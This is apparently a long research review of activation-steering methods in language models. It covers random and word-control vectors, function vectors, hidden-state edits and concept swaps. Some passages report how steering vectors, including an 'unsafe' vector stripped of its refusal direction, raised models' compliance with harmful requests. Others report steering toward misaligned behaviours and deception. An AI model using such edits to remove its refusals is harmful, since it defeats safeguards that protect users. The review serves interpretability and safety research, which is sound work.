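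*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a random vector. Llama 3.1 models had to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?" and to invent words for what they found. The 8-billion-parameter model reported "glints" while examining its own processing, and described how light glints off a lake, ten times each. Dadfar built a steering vector from the difference between the average last-layer activations at the single token "glint" in these two contexts.

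Dadfar then added the direction at an early layer and counted introspective words, such as "loop" and "shimmer". Over 200 runs, steering raised their frequency from 11.2 to 14.1 per 1,000 characters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the frequency rose from 13.8 to 16.6 with a neutral prompt, and from 10.5 to 13.6 when the prompt told the model it had no inner life. A random direction produced text that lost much more of its content in a paraphrase test. Dadfar concluded that the real direction works "at a semantic level, not merely as a vocabulary trigger".

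This doesn't follow, because a random direction doesn't trigger particular vocabulary either. The main outcome is a word count, and Dadfar's method of building the vector makes word promotion likely. Last-layer activations feed straight into the unembedding, so subtracting one context's activations from the other's gives the difference between the words the model predicts after "glint" in each, perhaps "of recognition" in one and "off the water" in the other. The token "glint" occurs in both contexts and should largely cancel. Even so, some steered runs used "Glint" as the name of an observation or as their final word, although the prompt did not contain it.

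Dadfar also reports that five random directions all produced analytical text in the third person, whereas the real direction produced first-person accounts of experience. With five random vectors, the p-value can't be lower than 0.17. But the published example of a random run is in the first person ("I process the prompt"). It differs from the steered example mainly in vocabulary, using "analyzing" and "query" where the steered text uses "feel" and "itch".

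Two other results fit word promotion or disruption just as well. The vector produced almost no introspective words in recipes, computer code or an explanation of photosynthesis. A constant push toward those words could have the same result, because they are very unlikely in such texts to begin with. Subtracting the vector did not suppress introspection, and at a strength of −3 the text broke into fragments with 181 invented terms. Dadfar infers that the direction governs how well the model integrates its text, but runs at +3 were also erratic, so the fragmentation may instead come from too large a push.

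### A vector built from related words

A suitable control would promote the same words without the goal, belief or state in the label. Dadfar had the material for one from testing whether the word "loop" tracks repetitive activations only during self-examination. For that test, the model wrote about roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges, and these texts contained about nine times as many loop words as the self-examinations. (The correlation was 0.44 in 50 self-examinations and 0.05 in 25 descriptive texts, but by a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time if there were no real difference.) Taking the activations for these texts and subtracting those for texts on the same subjects without loop words would give a vector that favours the vocabulary but has nothing to do with self-examination.

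For the beginner vector, the researcher could collect sentences in which "simple", "basic" and "easy" have nothing to do with learners, such as a review of a simple jacket or a report on basic chemicals. She would contrast these with similar sentences that lack the words to get a new vector. She would then adjust its dose until the steered answers contain these words as often as they do with v, rather than matching the two vectors by length. Then she would ask both steered models to choose between two books.

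If the model chooses the introductory book more often with v than with the word vector, the promoted words don't explain the difference. If both vectors work equally well, the success of v no longer supports a claim about the user. Equal success still wouldn't prove that v works through the words, because the word vector may contain meaning too. For example, the vector that Wang and colleagues built from word clues for "refusal" made a model refuse.

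### An agent that a targeted vector could not redirect

Random vectors are especially useful for comparison when a targeted vector has only a small effect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid, where it had to collect a key and pass a locked door to reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in text and then moved left, right, up or down. In every test case, probes on its activations before it reasoned correctly identified whether it held the key. Yet the model sometimes chose bad moves, and in three examples it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and chose that direction anyway.

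Okcu and colleagues measured this mismatch as the belief-action gap, which is how much worse a move is than the best move given what the probes decode. Reasoning cut the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's location became harder to decode. The improvement in moves therefore did not depend on the probes decoding the grid more accurately.

They then tried to change the model's moves by steering up to the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. A vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, and so did a random vector of the same norm. Without this comparison, the 3.6 per cent might have been mistaken for evidence that the move's vector had weak control over the model's choice. The random vector's rate is above zero because any disturbance will occasionally change a close decision to the intended move.

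The vector may have failed because it was applied too late. The model's preferred move had typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and steering the final tokens left the earlier text unchanged. Replacing the whole state of those tokens with the state from another decision redirected 20.8 per cent of moves at the best layer. Adding one sentence to the text in favour of the second-choice move was much more effective, switching the model's choice in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95 per cent. Okcu and colleagues had also picked this place in the reasoning because they could decode how decided the model was there, which is a different property from the move it preferred. They conclude only that the edits they tried did not reliably control the action, and leave open whether the model uses the information.

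### Whether other vectors would do as well

Venkatesh and Kurapath use comparison vectors for a more general argument, that successful steering cannot identify one direction as the model's representation of a concept. For a small steering vector,

change in logits ≈ Jv

where J stands for W(I + M), the direct and indirect paths combined. Suppose an idle vector n exists, one for which Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect on the output. Since n can have any length, infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. In a toy model where the logits depend only on the first coordinate, (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −7) all steer identically.

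The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. All of these vectors share the component that produces the effect, here the 3 in the first coordinate. So v may contain components that have no effect, but its effective part is not arbitrary. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt, and their proof does not show that these vectors do.

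Their main experiment covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They steered each model with v, and then with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored the answers to 100 prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between the two conditions was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. But both conditions included v, so the result doesn't show that a perpendicular vector can replace it. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees.

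A second test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured how far the logits moved. The perpendicular vectors moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama. Despite this effect, they presumably leave a formality score unchanged because a random change in the logits favours formal and informal words about equally.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits 27 to 53 per cent less than replacing v with a random vector did. Replacing v makes two changes, removing one vector and adding another. Two perpendicular steps of equal length end √2 times as far from the start as one step does. If every direction affected the logits equally, adding would cause 1/√2, or 0.71, of the change that replacing causes. The measured ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and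 0.73.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the steered answers differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which the researchers call their most striking case. But the answers would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much, and the 0.19 figure doesn't include a comparison with the unsteered model. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so they could equally well have tested the reversed vector, which has a cosine of +0.54 with v.

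A perpendicular vector can in principle do the whole job by itself, if v contains enough idle material. Write v as e + n, where e is the effective part and n an idle part perpendicular to it. Then

w = e − (|e|²/|n|²) n

is perpendicular to v but has the same effective part. For v = (3, 4) in the toy model, w is (3, −2.25). In the vectors that Gao and colleagues built for social norms, the part that moved the answer letters made up about 15 per cent of the squared length. By this formula, a vector perpendicular to the original and less than half as long would move the letters about as much. Two perpendicular steering vectors can therefore work in the same way.

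Experiments with vectors that really are perpendicular have had mixed results. Sinii and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Jacob G-W and Alexander Turner that reports more than 800 "orthogonal" (mutually perpendicular) vectors for making a model write code. But in their own experiments, perpendicular vectors did not work as well as the originals. The original vectors at layers 14 and 15 raised the Qwen model's average accuracy in mathematics from 14 per cent to 40 and 39 per cent, respectively. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new vector at each layer, constrained to be perpendicular to the original, and neither matched the original's performance.

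This may be because training starts from zero and mostly adds components that affect the reward. The trained vectors should therefore contain few components that have no effect, and w would have to be very long. A difference of means can contain many more of them. The result suggests that the choice of direction matters for trained vectors, although a vector that falls short of the original may still have a large effect. For vectors built by contrast, Venkatesh and Kurapath are still right about the more modest point that successful steering doesn't show that even most of v has anything to do with the behaviour.

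### How to measure off-target effects

A steering vector may change other behaviours even if it outperforms every comparison vector on its target behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a vector for happiness made a model comply with harmful requests, and steering a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

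To look for such off-target effects, the researcher can score every vector on every behaviour, including some unrelated to any label, such as factual accuracy, refusals and answer length. She also scores random vectors to get a baseline for each behaviour. Suppose the beginner vector raises a flattery score by 8 points, while random vectors change it by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The increase is four standard deviations above the baseline, so general disruption from adding a vector is an unlikely cause. Either the vector contains something besides expertise, or the model flatters beginners more.

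The researcher should therefore write down in advance what the label predicts. If the model takes the user for a beginner, it should give more definitions and easier examples. Shorter answers are a less clear prediction, because explaining terms takes space. The number of comparisons also matters, because testing 50 vectors on 50 behaviours gives 2,450 pairings of a vector with a behaviour it wasn't meant to change, and about 120 of them would pass a 5 per cent test by chance.

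Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from writing styles and personality traits to deception and imitations of Marie Curie. These were enough for a grid of this size, but they scored each vector only on its own trait and on the coherence and relevance of the answers. They also compared steering with telling the model to adopt the behaviour.

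| Average score, 0 to 100 | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering had large side effects. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Bas and Novak observe that steered models often abandoned the question and produced only the steered behaviour. The averages cover all trials, so the side effects may be smaller at a well-chosen steering strength.

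They conclude that steering adjusts dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the vector changes tone and vocabulary and the grader needs little more than that to recognise neuroticism. But an imitation of Curie has to get her life and work right, which is difficult in half-coherent text.

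Bas and Novak found that steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and they infer that models have a distinct representation of hallucination that is easy to amplify. The low coherence casts more doubt on this result, because the grader may have scored garbled text as hallucination. Steering with a random vector that lowers coherence by the same amount would show how much of the 60 points is specific to the hallucination vector.

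### Several concepts in one vector

Some off-target effects arise because a difference of means combines several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues separated such vectors into parts. They recorded a model's activations at every token of medical and general answers, then subtracted from each medical activation the most similar general one. This gave thousands of small steering vectors instead of one average. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each input as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. The set had 16 directions, and each reconstruction used about four.

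The researchers steered with each direction to find out what it does, and had a language model describe how the answers changed. Three quarters of the way through a Qwen model, the medical vector separated into directions for cell-signalling terms, treatment jargon, references to research studies, and talk of diseases and complications. At the same depth in a Llama model, one of the directions just made the model use the word "patients" often. A vector that seems to represent a subject can include a component that does little more than make one word more likely.

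The separate directions also had more consistent effects across instructions than the full medical vector. For each of 128 instructions, a language model named the main concept that steering had added to the answer. In that layer of the Llama model, the average similarity between these concepts was 0.14 for the full vector and 0.41 for the separate directions. Part of the improvement comes from selection, since Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only directions with a clear and distinct effect. Randomly drawn individual differences also became more consistent after the same selection.

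In both models, a vector for unsafe answers, built by contrasting harmful exchanges with safe ones, contained a direction for refusing or for objecting that a request is illegal. Harmful material may well prime a model to object, which would explain this direction. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the refusal direction, rescaled the vector and measured how far the models complied with harmful requests.

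| Compliance score | No steering | "Unsafe" vector | Same vector without the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, half depth | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, three-quarter depth | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, half depth | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, three-quarter depth | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The original vector had almost no effect in three of the four cases. At half depth, removing its refusal component revealed a clear effect that this component had apparently been cancelling. A vector can therefore fail to steer because its components counteract each other, as well as because the model lacks a usable representation of unsafe behaviour.

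Rescaling complicates the comparison because it strengthens whatever remains. If the removed direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the vector, the rest would grow by 15 per cent. Removing an unrelated direction with the same cosine would show how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

The beginner vector could be a similar mixture, with one direction for the word "basics", another for a patient tone and a third for the user's level of expertise. The researcher could steer with each direction separately and check which ones change the book the model recommends. If only the "basics" direction raises the simplicity score and none of the directions changes the recommendation, the original label was wrong.

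## Whether later computation uses the edited value

If a steered model recommends the introductory book, that is better evidence than if it writes "basics" more often. But the word "introductory" is also associated with beginners, and a vector might favour that option through the association alone. An answer that depends on both the new value and something the vector doesn't contain is more convincing. Suppose a model keeps a running total of 3, and a researcher changes the internal value to 5. A model that uses the edited value will write 7 if the next instruction is "add 2" and 10 if it is "double it". An edit that only made the token "5" more likely would produce neither answer.

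In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) count an edit as a change of state only if later computation uses the new value according to its meaning. They first built a model in which such an edit works, then tested whether a common kind of steering vector works the same way.

### A hidden bit and the moves that update it

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on an artificial game. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes the state after each move. Each state consists of a region (C, F, J or M) and a phase (P or R). The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order. Move Q followed by move T leads to the same region as T followed by Q, but to the opposite phase. They call the phase the hidden bit because a tally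 of the moves is not enough to determine it. They used two sets of rules, one from the quaternion group and one from the dihedral group, the two eight-element groups in which the order of multiplication matters.

Suppose the model starts in region C with phase P, makes move Q and writes "F P". If the next move is Q again, the rules lead to region C with phase R. If it is W, which undoes Q, they lead to region C with phase P. Had the phase been R instead of P, both results would be reversed. The correct next phase is therefore:

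| Current phase | Next move is Q | Next move is W |
|---|---|---|
| P, as printed | R | P |
| R, after the edit | P | R |

Shih and colleagues edited the activation at layer 12 of 28, at the token where the model had just printed the phase. They added the difference between the average activations for the two phases, restricted to 16 directions of the residual stream. The text still read P, while the edited activation stood for R. If the edit only made the letter R more likely, the model would write R in both columns, but if it changed the state, the model would write P before move Q and R before move W.

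The model wrote the phase that follows from the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in the quaternion game and 91 per cent in the dihedral game. After edits of the same kind in random or perpendicular directions, it did so in only about 2 per cent of cases, nearly always continuing from the printed phase instead. The phase has only two values, so a damaged model that guessed would write the phase that follows from the edited state about half the time. Disruption therefore doesn't explain either result.

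To check that the edit didn't carry a fixed answer, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that leads to the opposite phase. The model's answer changed with the move. It matched the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in the quaternion game and 68 in the dihedral game, or about 79 and 84 per cent correct. A constant push towards P or R can't explain this, because it would act in the same direction whatever the move.

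Another possible explanation is that the activation contains a ready-made answer, just as the beginner vector may contain a prepared opening like "Let's start with the basics". This could happen because the prompt lists all the moves at the start, so the model may already have computed the next phase by the time it prints the current one. Shih and colleagues tested this by inserting an activation from another run, in which the model was in the state they wanted to insert but the next move led to a different phase. If the activation supplied a ready-made answer, the model would give the other run's answer. It did so in only 20 per cent of quaternion cases and 10 per cent of dihedral ones, and followed the current move in the rest.

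Two comparison models illustrate the difference between a value that a probe can read and one that the model uses. One was the original Qwen model, and the other was trained on the same moves but wrote only the final state. A probe could read the current phase perfectly from the edited token in all three models, because the phase is the printed letter. But both comparison models performed at chance after the edit. They may have had no update rule to apply. In the quaternion game, probes could barely predict the next phase from the comparison models' activations (54 and 52 per cent, against 97 per cent in the model that wrote every state).

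Shih and colleagues also found where later computation uses the edited value. In the quaternion game, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect. That connection runs from the current phase to the position where the model predicts the next phase. In the dihedral game, they had to block four connections to remove 69 per cent. Editing one direction out of 3,584 was enough in the quaternion game, and editing two was enough in the dihedral game.

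The results also held in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which followed the edited state in 93 and 94 per cent of cases. They were weaker when the Qwen model wrote its own trace and Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit. In the dihedral game, 90 per cent of the next phases and 85 per cent of the final answers followed the edited state. In the quaternion game, 72 per cent of the final answers followed it, but only 66 per cent of the next phases did, which was below the 70 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance.

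The hidden bit is an easy case in that flipping it always flips the next phase too, so the edited run is a mirror image of the original. With more than two phases, the model could go wrong in more ways, so a correct continuation would be stronger evidence.

The larger limitation is that Shih and colleagues trained the model on more than 11,000 examples in which it wrote down its state after every move. The experiment shows that a small edit can change a value that a language model then uses. But nobody trained ordinary models to write down what a user wants, and there is no exact rule for updating it, so the experiment doesn't show that they keep such a value for it.

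### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues chose function vectors for the comparison. These vectors make a model perform a task even when the prompt lacks instructions or contains misleading examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced them, defining each as the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that adding such a vector to an unrelated prompt makes large models perform the task.

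To build a function vector for translating English into Spanish, a researcher writes prompts with ten examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new English word. She also writes shuffled versions, in which "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The shuffled prompts contain the same words but no longer demonstrate translation. She then runs the model on a shuffled prompt, replaces the output of one attention head with its average over the correct prompts, and records the change in the probability of the right answer:

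score of a head = p(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(correct answer, without the replacement)

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes this procedure in detail. The researcher picks the heads with the highest scores and adds up their average outputs to get the function vector.

Shih and colleagues first adapted the method to the quaternion game. Their vector produced the intended next phase in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the direct edit's 80 per cent, but the two methods changed the residual stream differently. The function vector's change was 2.19 times as long, had a median cosine of 0.254 with the direct edit, and had only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. They conclude that steering can succeed without writing directly to where the model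 keeps its state.

A shared mechanism is more plausible than this suggests. The vector is 2.19 times as long as the direct edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so its component along the edit is about 0.56 times the edit's length. That is slightly more than half the distance between the average activations for P and R, which could be enough to flip the bit in many cases. The rest of the vector may have no effect, like the components that make steering vectors non-identifiable. Steering with each part separately would show which one changes the phase.

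### A vector much larger than the natural change

Ordinary language tasks don't have a known update rule like the hidden-bit game's, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction on two of them. If a function vector works by recreating the model's activation when it performs the task normally, then inserting that normal activation should work too. The vector should also work when its length equals that of the difference between the normal activation and the one it replaces.

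They used one task in each of two models, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they used separate prompts to choose a layer and dose at which steering would be effective. They then tested 64 new shuffled prompts and measured the rise in the log-odds of the right answer against another answer from the same task.

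For comparison, they took the model's activations on the matching correct prompt and inserted them at the last token of the shuffled prompt, after the steering layer and every later one. This includes the final layer, so the model is virtually certain to give the same answer as it does to the correct prompt. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of inserting these activations. "Full length" means the length of the function vector at the chosen dose.

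| Change to the model's run on a shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, inserted at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to full length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, full length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
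| Random vector, full length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Transplanting the correct prompt's activation at one layer had less than 2 per cent of the yardstick's effect in either model. The function vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When scaled to natural length, they had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that a steering vector can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at that layer.

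For Qwen, dividing 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which is the effect measured at natural length. This suggests that the vector is about equally effective per unit of length at both lengths, and that it has to be very long to change the answer. For Llama, the same division gives 0.032, about twice the measured effect, so the longer vector was somewhat more effective per unit of length.

The natural change was probably so weak because of the choice of layer. The function vectors came from attention heads that are all in later layers than the one where Shih and colleagues added them. When the model performs the task normally, these heads write to the last token only after the steering layer, so an activation taken from that layer can't contain their output, and transplanting it was unlikely to convey the task. Repeating the experiment just after the heads would better test whether the natural activation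 is enough. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent the task at another position or layer, spread it over several activations, or construct it later.

Adding the vector early might still lead later layers to build the natural task representation. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should survive the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across both models and four tasks, the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

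This is evidence against an early conversion, but the subtraction may do more than remove the vector. If the layers in between had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the activations in the opposite direction.

### What the other large vectors did

The direction of the vector mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, no other vector of the same length brought the model much closer to the right answer. In Qwen, the enlarged natural change and a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the vector for the right task, so the label "present to past" doesn't explain the effect there. The random vector had a weaker effect, but Shih and colleagues tried only one per model.

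They also swapped the meanings of answer labels, much as Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation does. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and then to the other. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 relative to label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

part that follows the meaning = (g₀ − g₁)/2

part that stays with the label = (g₀ + g₁)/2

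A vector that promoted the correct answer, whatever its label, would have a positive meaning part and no label part. The meaning part was negative in both models, at −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. In Qwen the label part was −1.094, so the vector pushed towards label 1 under both assignments. Both models handled the swap fairly well without steering, with Qwen following the assigned labels on 93 per cent of the pairs and Llama on 70 per cent.

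The test rules out an abstract signal for "the correct answer". It is weaker evidence about whether the vector represents a task, because there is no obvious reason why a vector that makes a model translate into Spanish would also help it choose between two arbitrary labels.

The transplants, the test at natural length and the comparisons at equal length each cover only one selected task and layer per model. The experiments tested Qwen and Llama on different tasks, at different layers and with different doses, so the contrast between them may come more from the tasks than from the models. The results still show that a steering vector can have a large effect on behaviour, and even clearly outperform other vectors of the same length, without evidence that the model uses the edited activation as it would use one it produced itself.

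### An answer that becomes readable mid-network

Simple word promotion can't explain how the same function vector can lead to "walked" after "walk" and "sang" after "sing", when the vector contains neither word. The vector's effect depends on the prompt, as it should if the vector changes the task, but the prompt may already supply the task.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on twelve tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts with correct examples and those for prompts with incorrect ones. Steering often worked well. It produced the right past tense in 82 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the vectors still worked on most tasks when the prompt was reworded.

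However, every prompt template named the task, as in "The past tense of {X} is", so the vector didn't have to specify it. The vector may only have made the model more likely to give a short, direct answer instead of continuing the sentence some other way. Nadaf also found that steering worked best on tasks the models could already do (correlations of 0.73 to 0.87), and concluded that the vectors redirect existing abilities.

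Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the steered activations to see whether the right answer appeared before the end of the network. It did in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. On questions about an object's colour, steering with one of the templates raised the share of prompts with the right answer among the lens's top ten tokens from 1 to 92 per cent. In Llama and Gemma, steering hardly changed the lens results on tasks where the lens had shown nothing without steering. In the base Llama model, steering on capital cities reached 88 per cent accuracy, but the lens never showed the answer in more than 8 per cent of cases.

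Nadaf proposes two mechanisms. In Mistral, the vectors would rewrite the intermediate representations to contain the answer. In Llama and Gemma, they would act more like an instruction than an answer, changing how attention or the feed-forward blocks process the input without leaving a visible trace in the residual stream. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves, which returned fragments like "deo" and "aber" even for vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy. But the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied were just as unreadable until single attention heads turned them into words about refusing.

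Differences in scoring could account for part of the contrast between the models. The logit lens score counts only the first token of the answer, while the steering score accepts the answer anywhere in a short completion. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so any answer that the model writes as its next token must be readable there. If Nadaf's steered readings include that layer, as the unsteered ones do, a peak of 8 per cent is compatible with an accuracy of 88 per cent only because the two scores measure different things.

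Llama may therefore have written a few other words before the capital, whereas Mistral gave the colour at once. In the task of naming a word's first letter, a completion of a few tokens will often contain the right letter by chance. Scoring only the next token in both measurements would show how much of the difference between the model families remains.

Even a clear trace in Mistral would not settle the main question. It would mean that the model had reached the answer before the last layer, which could happen whether the vector changed a representation of the task or just made a direct reply more likely.

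### A concept swap whose answer is a different word

Another way to separate the effect of a value from the effect of its vocabulary is to insert one concept and look for a different word that follows from it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses incomplete sentences that describe a concept without naming it. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To finish it, the model has to infer "black hole" from the description, and then "event horizon" from "black hole".

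Gong and colleagues chose the concepts, relations and answers, had the language model GPT-5.5 write the sentences in pairs, and kept 1,200 pairs after checking them. Both sentences in a pair ask for the same relation, such as the boundary or inventor of something, but for different concepts. While the model being tested processed one sentence, they removed the component of the residual stream that represented its concept and added the direction for the other sentence's concept. If the model applies the relation to the inserted concept, it should give the other sentence's answer.

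To get a direction for each concept, they had the model read the concept's name followed by a fixed sentence about the capital of France. They subtracted the usual activations on that sentence and averaged the result, so the direction came only from positions after the name. They then added the direction at the strength it had in the other, unedited sentence. Unlike the function vectors above, the inserted concept was therefore no stronger at any layer than the model's own version, although the edit covered several layers.

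The table gives the results for the main version of the method in the best and worst of five models. A swap is clean if the new answer was among the ten most likely continuations and the old answer was not.

| Edit | Llama, 70 billion parameters: new answer in top ten | Llama: clean swap | Qwen, 27 billion parameters: new answer in top ten | Qwen: clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 60.2% | 59.0% | 27.6% | 15.7% |
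| Only add the new concept | 58.0% | 54.9% | 20.1% | 6.8% |
| Only remove the old concept | 5.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Add a random direction of matched strength | 1.7% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Damage to the old concept can't alone explain the full swap's success, because removing that concept rarely brought up the new answer. Promoting the new concept's name can't explain it either, because the name is not the answer. In the three other models, the full swap succeeded cleanly in 38 to 44 per cent of trials. However, a place among the top ten is a generous criterion, because a model could meet it without ever writing the new answer.

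The vector might also promote words associated with the concept. Texts about black holes often mention event horizons, so a direction for "black hole" could raise the logits of both terms. Every swap in the study kept the relation the same, so the study couldn't show whether inserting one concept leads the model to give different answers to different questions.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an experiment that tested the same edit with different questions. They describe a small set of internal representations of the concepts that Claude is reasoning with. When "France" is active in this set, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Ojha's account of the experiments, *Mind the J-Space*, the researchers replaced "France" with "China", and Claude then named Beijing as the capital, the yuan as the currency,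 Asia as the continent and Chinese as the language. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" while Claude was answering how many legs an animal that spins webs has, it answered six.

An edit that gives four suitable answers is stronger evidence than one that gives a single answer. Yet word promotion could still produce this result if the question helps select the answer. Suppose the edit raises the logits of "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "yuan" equally. A question about a capital already favours the names of capitals, so the model answers "Beijing", and it answers "yuan" to a question about a currency for the same reason. The answer "six" is harder to explain this way because "six" is a common word used in many other contexts, though texts about ants do mention their six legs.

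The hidden-bit experiment doesn't have this weakness, because P and R are the possible answers every time. The edit from P to R made the model favour P before one move and R before another, so the edit must interact with the move somewhere in the later layers.

### One edit and two requests for a user goal

The same reasoning gives a test for a vector labelled as a user's goal. The researcher needs two requests with the same possible answers, in which the goal favours opposite ones. Suppose she has a vector for "the user wants to save money", built by contrast with "the user wants to save time". She adds it at the same dose while the model answers each of these invented requests:

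| Request | If the vector changes the goal | If the vector promotes "train" |
|---|---|---|
| "Train or bus? The train costs £18 and takes five hours. The bus costs £31 and takes three." | Moves towards the train | Moves towards the train |
| "Train or bus? The train costs £31 and takes three hours. The bus costs £18 and takes five." | Moves towards the bus | Moves towards the train |

Neither "train" nor "bus" is especially associated with saving money, so the model can only choose correctly by combining the goal with the prices in the request. Promoting words like "cheap" and "budget" might change how the model explains its choice, but wouldn't by itself make it favour the train in one case and the bus in the other.

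The researcher can separate the two effects with the same arithmetic that Shih and colleagues used for the labels. Let c₁ be the change in the log-odds of "train" against "bus" on the first request, and c₂ the change on the second. The part that follows the goal is (c₁ − c₂)/2, and the part that stays with the word is (c₁ + c₂)/2. If c₁ is 2.4 and c₂ is −1.6, the goal part is 2.0 and the word part is 0.4. If both changes are 2.0, the goal part is zero, even though the first request alone would look like a success.

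She should first check that the unsteered model gives opposite recommendations when the user writes "I need to save money" before each request. If it doesn't, she could conclude little from the vector's failure. She can also use the sentence to judge the steering strength, by measuring how far it moves the residual stream at the steering layer and comparing that distance with the vector's length. A vector that works only when it is many times longer than that distance may still be useful for controlling the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally represents the goal this way.

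A researcher can test whether an inserted activation carries a goal or a ready-made answer by using a conversation where the two would lead to different recommendations. For example, she takes an activation from a conversation in which the user wants to save money and the train is cheaper, and inserts it into one where the bus is cheaper. If the model now recommends the train, the activation probably carried the earlier recommendation. If it recommends the bus, the model has combined the inserted goal with the new prices.

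A reversal would not show whose goal the vector has changed. The vector might make low prices more attractive in every recommendation, whoever is travelling. To test this, the researcher could add a request about someone else, such as "My brother has plenty of money and only wants to arrive early. Which should he take?" If the vector changed only the user's goal, the advice for the brother should stay the same.

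## Steering what the model takes a person to be or to believe

The beginner vector is hypothetical, but researchers have built vectors labelled with a user's age, income or education, and others labelled with what a character in a story believes.

### A dashboard for the chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that shows what the model seems to assume about the user and lets the user change those assumptions. They used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which is now old, but two of the later studies below cite their work as a starting point.

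They had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. For each attribute they trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probe, they appended a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation at that sentence's final token. The control probe used the activation at the final token of the user's message itself, where the model is about to answer. To steer, they added a probe's weight vector to the activations in layers 20 to 29 at the last position, and repeated this until the answer was complete.

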